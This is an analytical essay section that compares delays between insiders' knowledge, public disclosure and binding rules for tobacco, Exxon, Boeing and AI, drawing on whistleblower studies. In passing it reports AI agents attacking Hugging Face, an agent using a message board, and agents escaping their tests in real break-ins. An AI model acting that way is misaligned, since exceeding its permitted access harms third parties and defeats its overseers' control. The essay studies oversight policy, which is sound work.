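Many people worry about AI, but few binding rules have followed so far. This section compares that delay with the older cases using two measures. The exposure lag runs from documented knowledge inside a company to its disclosure, and the action lag runs from disclosure to a binding change. In the table, lags that have not ended are measured to 5 December 2026.

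| Case | Documented inside | Made public | Exposure lag | Binding change | Action lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 17 July 1963 | 7 May 1994 | 30.8 years | 23 November 1998 | 4.5 years |
| Exxon | July 1977 | 15 September 2015 | 38.2 years | None comparable | 11.2 years so far |
| Boeing's factory | 9 June 2018 | December 2019 | 1.5 years | 27 December 2020 | 1 year |
| AI: extinction risk | No clear date | 30 May 2023 | Unknown | None that limits development | 3.5 years so far |
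| AI: OpenAI's exit contracts | 10 April 2023 | 17 May 2024 | 1.1 years | 29 September 2025 | 1.4 years |
| AI: attack on Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 day | None | 4.5 months so far |

### Why these dates

The tobacco dates track Addison Yeaman's memo on nicotine. The *New York Times* disclosed it on a Saturday, according to Stars and Stripes' *Research on smoking kept secret, report says* (1994), published the next day. The *Times* story, reprinted in The Roanoke Times as *Tobacco Company Kept Studies Quiet* (1994), says that some of the documents came from a government official disturbed by the tobacco executives' testimony to Congress. The binding change is the settlement with the states, which is a contract between them and the companies and was not passed by any legislature.

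James Black briefed Exxon managers in 1977, but his summary of the talk did not become public until Inside Climate News published *James Black Talk (1977)* in 2015. Nothing like the tobacco settlement has followed. Boulder's climate suit, filed in 2018, has not led to a jury trial or a judgment, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Three days after the Supreme Court hearing, a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's consumer protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell and BP (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling*, 2026). Vermont and New York have passed laws that make large oil companies pay for climate damage, but these laws charge companies for the effects of burning fuel, not for misleading anyone. Federal courts have struck down New York's law.

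The Boeing timeline runs from Ed Pierson's email to his testimony and then to the aviation safety law he helped shape. It is the clearest sequence of warning, disclosure and law, although Pierson had warned about the factory, not MCAS, the software that caused the crashes.

The table has three rows for AI because insiders have complained about different things. No one can calculate an exposure lag for extinction risk, because it is a forecast and no dated document has shown that a company knew more about it than its leaders admitted in public. The table therefore starts the action lag on the day the heads of leading AI companies signed the joint statement on extinction, although other people had warned about it for years. Someone who counts the EU's AI Act as a response could end the lag sooner, because the act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks,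 though it does not limit how capable those models may become.

For the exit contracts, the first date is when Sam Altman signed the company agreement that let OpenAI take back vested equity. The public date is the date of Kelsey Piper's first report, 1.1 years later. That gap is a minimum, because older versions of the agreement may exist. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back equity within six days of the report, but it could reverse that voluntary change, so the date of binding change is when California signed SB 53. The law is only a partial remedy, since it protects certain disclosures and does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general.

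The action lag is almost the same, just under 16 months, when measured from the "right to warn" letter of 4 June 2024. The letter was itself a public disclosure, so there is no exposure lag to measure. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, credits the letter with influencing SB 53. It may have helped, but California legislators were already debating an earlier AI bill when the letter appeared.

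The Hugging Face lag starts when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, so it excludes the nine days OpenAI took to make that connection.

### Other places to start the clock

Each exposure lag depends on what counts as knowing.

| Case | Alternative start | Exposure lag | In the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Company heads meet over the cancer studies, December 1953 | 40.4 years | 30.8 years |
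| Tobacco | Company research on nicotine, 1962 | About 32 years | 30.8 years |
| Tobacco | Philip Morris makes DeNoble withdraw his paper, summer 1983 | Almost 11 years | 30.8 years |
| Exxon | Managers receive the greenhouse briefing, 1982 | About 33 years | 38.2 years |
| Exxon | Memo proposes to emphasise uncertainty, 1988 | About 27 years | 38.2 years |
| Boeing | Test pilot finds a slow response "catastrophic", November 2012 | 6 to 8 years | 1.5 years |
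| Boeing | Engineer asks about the single sensor, December 2015 | 3 to 5 years | 1.5 years |
| AI contracts | OpenAI's legal team notices the problem, about April 2024 | About 1 month | 1.1 years |
| Hugging Face | One team sees an agent using a message board, late May 2026 | 7 to 8 weeks | 1 day |

The 1953 date is too early for a study of hidden knowledge. Excerpts in the Los Angeles Times (1994) show six company heads agreeing that "drastic action" was necessary, but published research and falling share prices had alarmed them, not discoveries in their own laboratories. There is a better case for starting in 1962, when the research traced in *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) began, though this hardly changes the result. The choice of starting point matters far more for Boeing. The ranges for the pilot's finding and the engineer's question cover the House committee's investigation, during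 which both became public. Both concern the software that brought the aircraft down, so they are better starting points than Pierson's email for measuring how long the fatal defect stayed hidden.

The choice of end date can change the lag just as much. Tobacco's action lag grows from 4.5 years to 12 if the binding change is the 2006 racketeering judgment, and to 15 if it is the 2009 act that gave the Food and Drug Administration a large role in regulating tobacco. Boeing's action lag is negative if the binding change is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order grounding the 737 MAX, which two crashes prompted nine months before Pierson testified.

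On almost any of these dates, the tobacco and Exxon lags are longer than the AI ones, but the comparison calls for caution because the table can include only secrets that have come out. In a young industry, those are necessarily secrets that were kept for a short time. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it cannot yet have kept a secret for 30 years. If an AI company wrote a damning memo in 2023 and hid it for as long as Brown & Williamson hid Yeaman's, the public would not see it until 2054. Exxon's secrets are still emerging. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes previously undisclosed papers about the company's internal deliberations, which the Massachusetts attorney general's office included in court filings.

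### Unfinished cases and laws that protect speakers

The 3.5-year action lag for extinction risk is a minimum, because the warning has not yet been acted on. Similarly, the tobacco companies had not signed the national settlement by November 1997, three and a half years after the Yeaman disclosure. An observer then could not have known whether the settlement was a year away or would never happen.

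Even when a warning has led to action, the action may address the wrong problem. SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, but it does not specify which risks are too great to take. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Much recent lawmaking on AI insiders also aims to encourage reporting. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, the law firm's survey of the past year, describes new laws and bills covering the AI industry and a reporting tool for the EU's AI Act. These measures reduce danger only if a report reaches someone who can act on it and does. The 2020 aviation law also required the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots. Under that requirement, the FAA would have had a reason to examine MCAS even if nobody at Boeing had complained.

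Tamara Schlinger, a lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General, writes that the tobacco settlement restricted advertising and that it raised cigarette prices because the companies pay the states according to how many cigarettes they sell. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 8.8% in 2017. Schlinger's association represents the officials who negotiated the settlement, and she accepts that other federal, state and local measures contributed to the decline.

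### Whether secrecy caused the delay

If secrecy was the main obstacle, people should have acted quickly wherever the danger was already public. Smoking is a good test, because the evidence came out before the companies had organised to dispute it. Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* counts five studies published within nine months in 1950 that linked smoking to lung cancer. The two largest were by Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham, published in May, and Doll and Hill (1950), *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, published in September. Recalculated with later methods, Wynder and Graham's American data imply that smokers had nearly seven times the risk of people who had never smoked, and Doll and Hill's British data imply about 14 times the risk.

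Most doctors and scientists were unconvinced. Many smoked, and the studies used an unfamiliar method, which compared the past habits of people who had lung cancer with those of people who did not. According to Thun, even Doll and Hill had expected road tar and exhaust fumes to be the cause. The cigarette companies' joint campaign did not begin until December 1953, so neither secrecy nor organised deception can explain much of the disbelief in the first three years.

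The Surgeon General's report came out on 11 January 1964, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General’s Report on Smoking and Health*. Warning labels followed in 1966 and a ban on broadcast advertising in 1971, decades before outsiders read Yeaman's memo. CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), a history by the US public health agency, reports that annual consumption peaked at 4,345 cigarettes per person in 1963 and fell to 2,261 by 1998. The share of adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 24.7% in 1997, but it had been roughly level since 1990, so nearly all of that decline came before the 1994 disclosure.

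Secrecy probably did delay the companies' legal liability. In Frontline's extracts from the memo, Yeaman observes that, with one exception, the companies had won every smoker's lawsuit that reached judgment, by arguing that smokers accepted the risk. That defence is harder to make once a jury can read that the seller privately called its product addictive. Massachusetts sued in 1995 and demanded, among other things, that the companies disclose their research on health and addiction, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*. The internal documents helped to make the companies pay in the national settlement three years later. Published science had already led to warning labels and an advertising ban.

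The history of climate warnings is stronger evidence against secrecy as the main cause of delay. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that burning fossil fuels was changing the atmosphere on a global scale (quoted in *The New York Review of Books*). Two years after Black's briefing at Exxon, a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney assessed the science for the White House. In the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report, the panel found no reason to doubt that rising carbon dioxide would change the climate, or to believe that the changes would be negligible. According to the foreword, the oceans would slow the visible effects, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". A retired Mobil executive sat on the board that issued the report.

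On 23 June 1988, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, 1988). He put the probability of so much warming happening by chance at about 1%, but cautioned that some of the detailed signs were only beginning to emerge. A senator who listened that day knew most of what Exxon's managers had learned from their own scientists. According to Columbia Climate School's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018), most scientists would say far too little had been done since.

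Exxon's memos became public 27 years after Hansen testified, so their secrecy cannot explain most of the inaction. The company's advertising may explain some of it, since it could persuade people who had heard the warning that the science was unsettled. Oil was also cheap and useful, and the worst damage was decades away. No experiment can show how much each of these factors mattered.

Secrecy mattered most at Boeing. If an FAA engineer had known about the redesigned MCAS before any airline flew the plane, they could have insisted that the system compare readings from both angle sensors. Exposure helps most when it reveals a specific fact to someone with authority over the product. The general warning that AI could cause extinction meets neither condition. It has been public for years, like the Charney report, and officials who hear it have no known defect to order a company to fix. Revealing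 a risk early may therefore not be enough to get it addressed sooner.

### What 30 earlier whistleblowers can show

Four industries are too few to reveal a typical delay. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, cover 15 industries and include John Barnett, the Boeing quality manager. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where facts were missing, they gave a range, from the figure if none of the unknown cases had the feature in question to the figure if all of them did.

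At least 67% of these people first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half went first to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end date, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven, with two outliers of 26 and 38 years.

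Between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged about half of their careers but helped 17 to 30% of them.

The three-year median measures the time from the start of the wrongdoing to its end. It is close to the two and a half years between Pierson's email and the aviation law, but the two aren't directly comparable because a law can pass without ending the wrongdoing. The median also leaves out about five ongoing cases with no known end date, which may have been among the longest.

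A larger problem is that Beri and Baker's sample, as they acknowledge, favours famous cases and includes only successful reports. A warning that a manager suppressed in 1985 is unlikely to have a Wikipedia entry. The study therefore cannot show what share of warnings are heard, how long an ordinary warning takes, or why some succeed and others fail.

The evidence also cannot show that reporting a problem outside the company works better than reporting it inside. If a manager fixes a fault that an engineer reported, no journalist writes about it, so successful internal reports would be missing from the lists. Failed ones would appear only if the person later went public. The shift towards telling outsiders is probably real, since a study without the same bias towards famous cases also found it. But the retaliation figures could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better story, or too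 low, because frightened people keep quiet about what happened to them.

Only 13% of the 30 sought anonymity, but the share may be much higher among AI insiders. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* selected a separate set of 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 and classed 16 as AI safety concerns. Its collection has six named cases from nearly a decade. AIWI reports that all six had an "impact" on the company, but this is close to true by definition, because AIWI counts public scrutiny as impact and chose cases that people had already heard of.

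### Whether AI is moving too fast for these lags

A state law followed an open letter after sixteen months, which is quick compared with the response to warnings about tobacco. That may still be too slow if the danger grows faster than lawmakers respond.

The forecasts leave very different amounts of time to act. Exxon's scientists expected warming to stand out from natural variation around 2000, about 23 years after Black's briefing. Jacob Coxon thought AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If a law responding to his resignation in September 2026 took as long as SB 53 did after the 2024 letter, it would arrive in the first days of January 2028. Evan Hubinger estimated a risk of more than 10% within a decade, and the same delay would use up about an eighth of that decade. If the sceptics are right, the delay would do no harm and might lead to a better law.

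A rule can also be out of date by the time it is adopted. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, doubles every six months. Over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/6), which is about six after 16 months and 512 after 54 months, the length of tobacco's action lag. If it doubles every two years instead, the factors are only 1.6 and 4.8. Doubling a test score need not double the danger, so the calculation shows only how much the result depends on the assumed pace. Cigarettes, by contrast, changed little between the *Times*'s publication of Yeaman's words and the settlement.

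Companies can also move ahead during the delay between a warning and the response to it. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model 38 days after announcing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The speed of AI development helps people who warn about it in one way, by producing evidence sooner. Climate scientists waited until 1995 for the United Nations panel to announce that it had detected a human effect on the climate. People who warned about AI agents escaping their tests could point to real break-ins within a few years.

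Governments respond fastest when they already have the power to act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, using authority it already had, whereas Congress took another 21 months to change the law. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to order a company to stop training or running a model. The July 2026 petition asked governments to help build the means of slowing AI development before anyone needs them, which would let governments act sooner on a future warning without requiring agreement now on how great the danger is. But governments might still not use that power in time. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time in the four months between the crashes, when its own analysts were predicting more of them.
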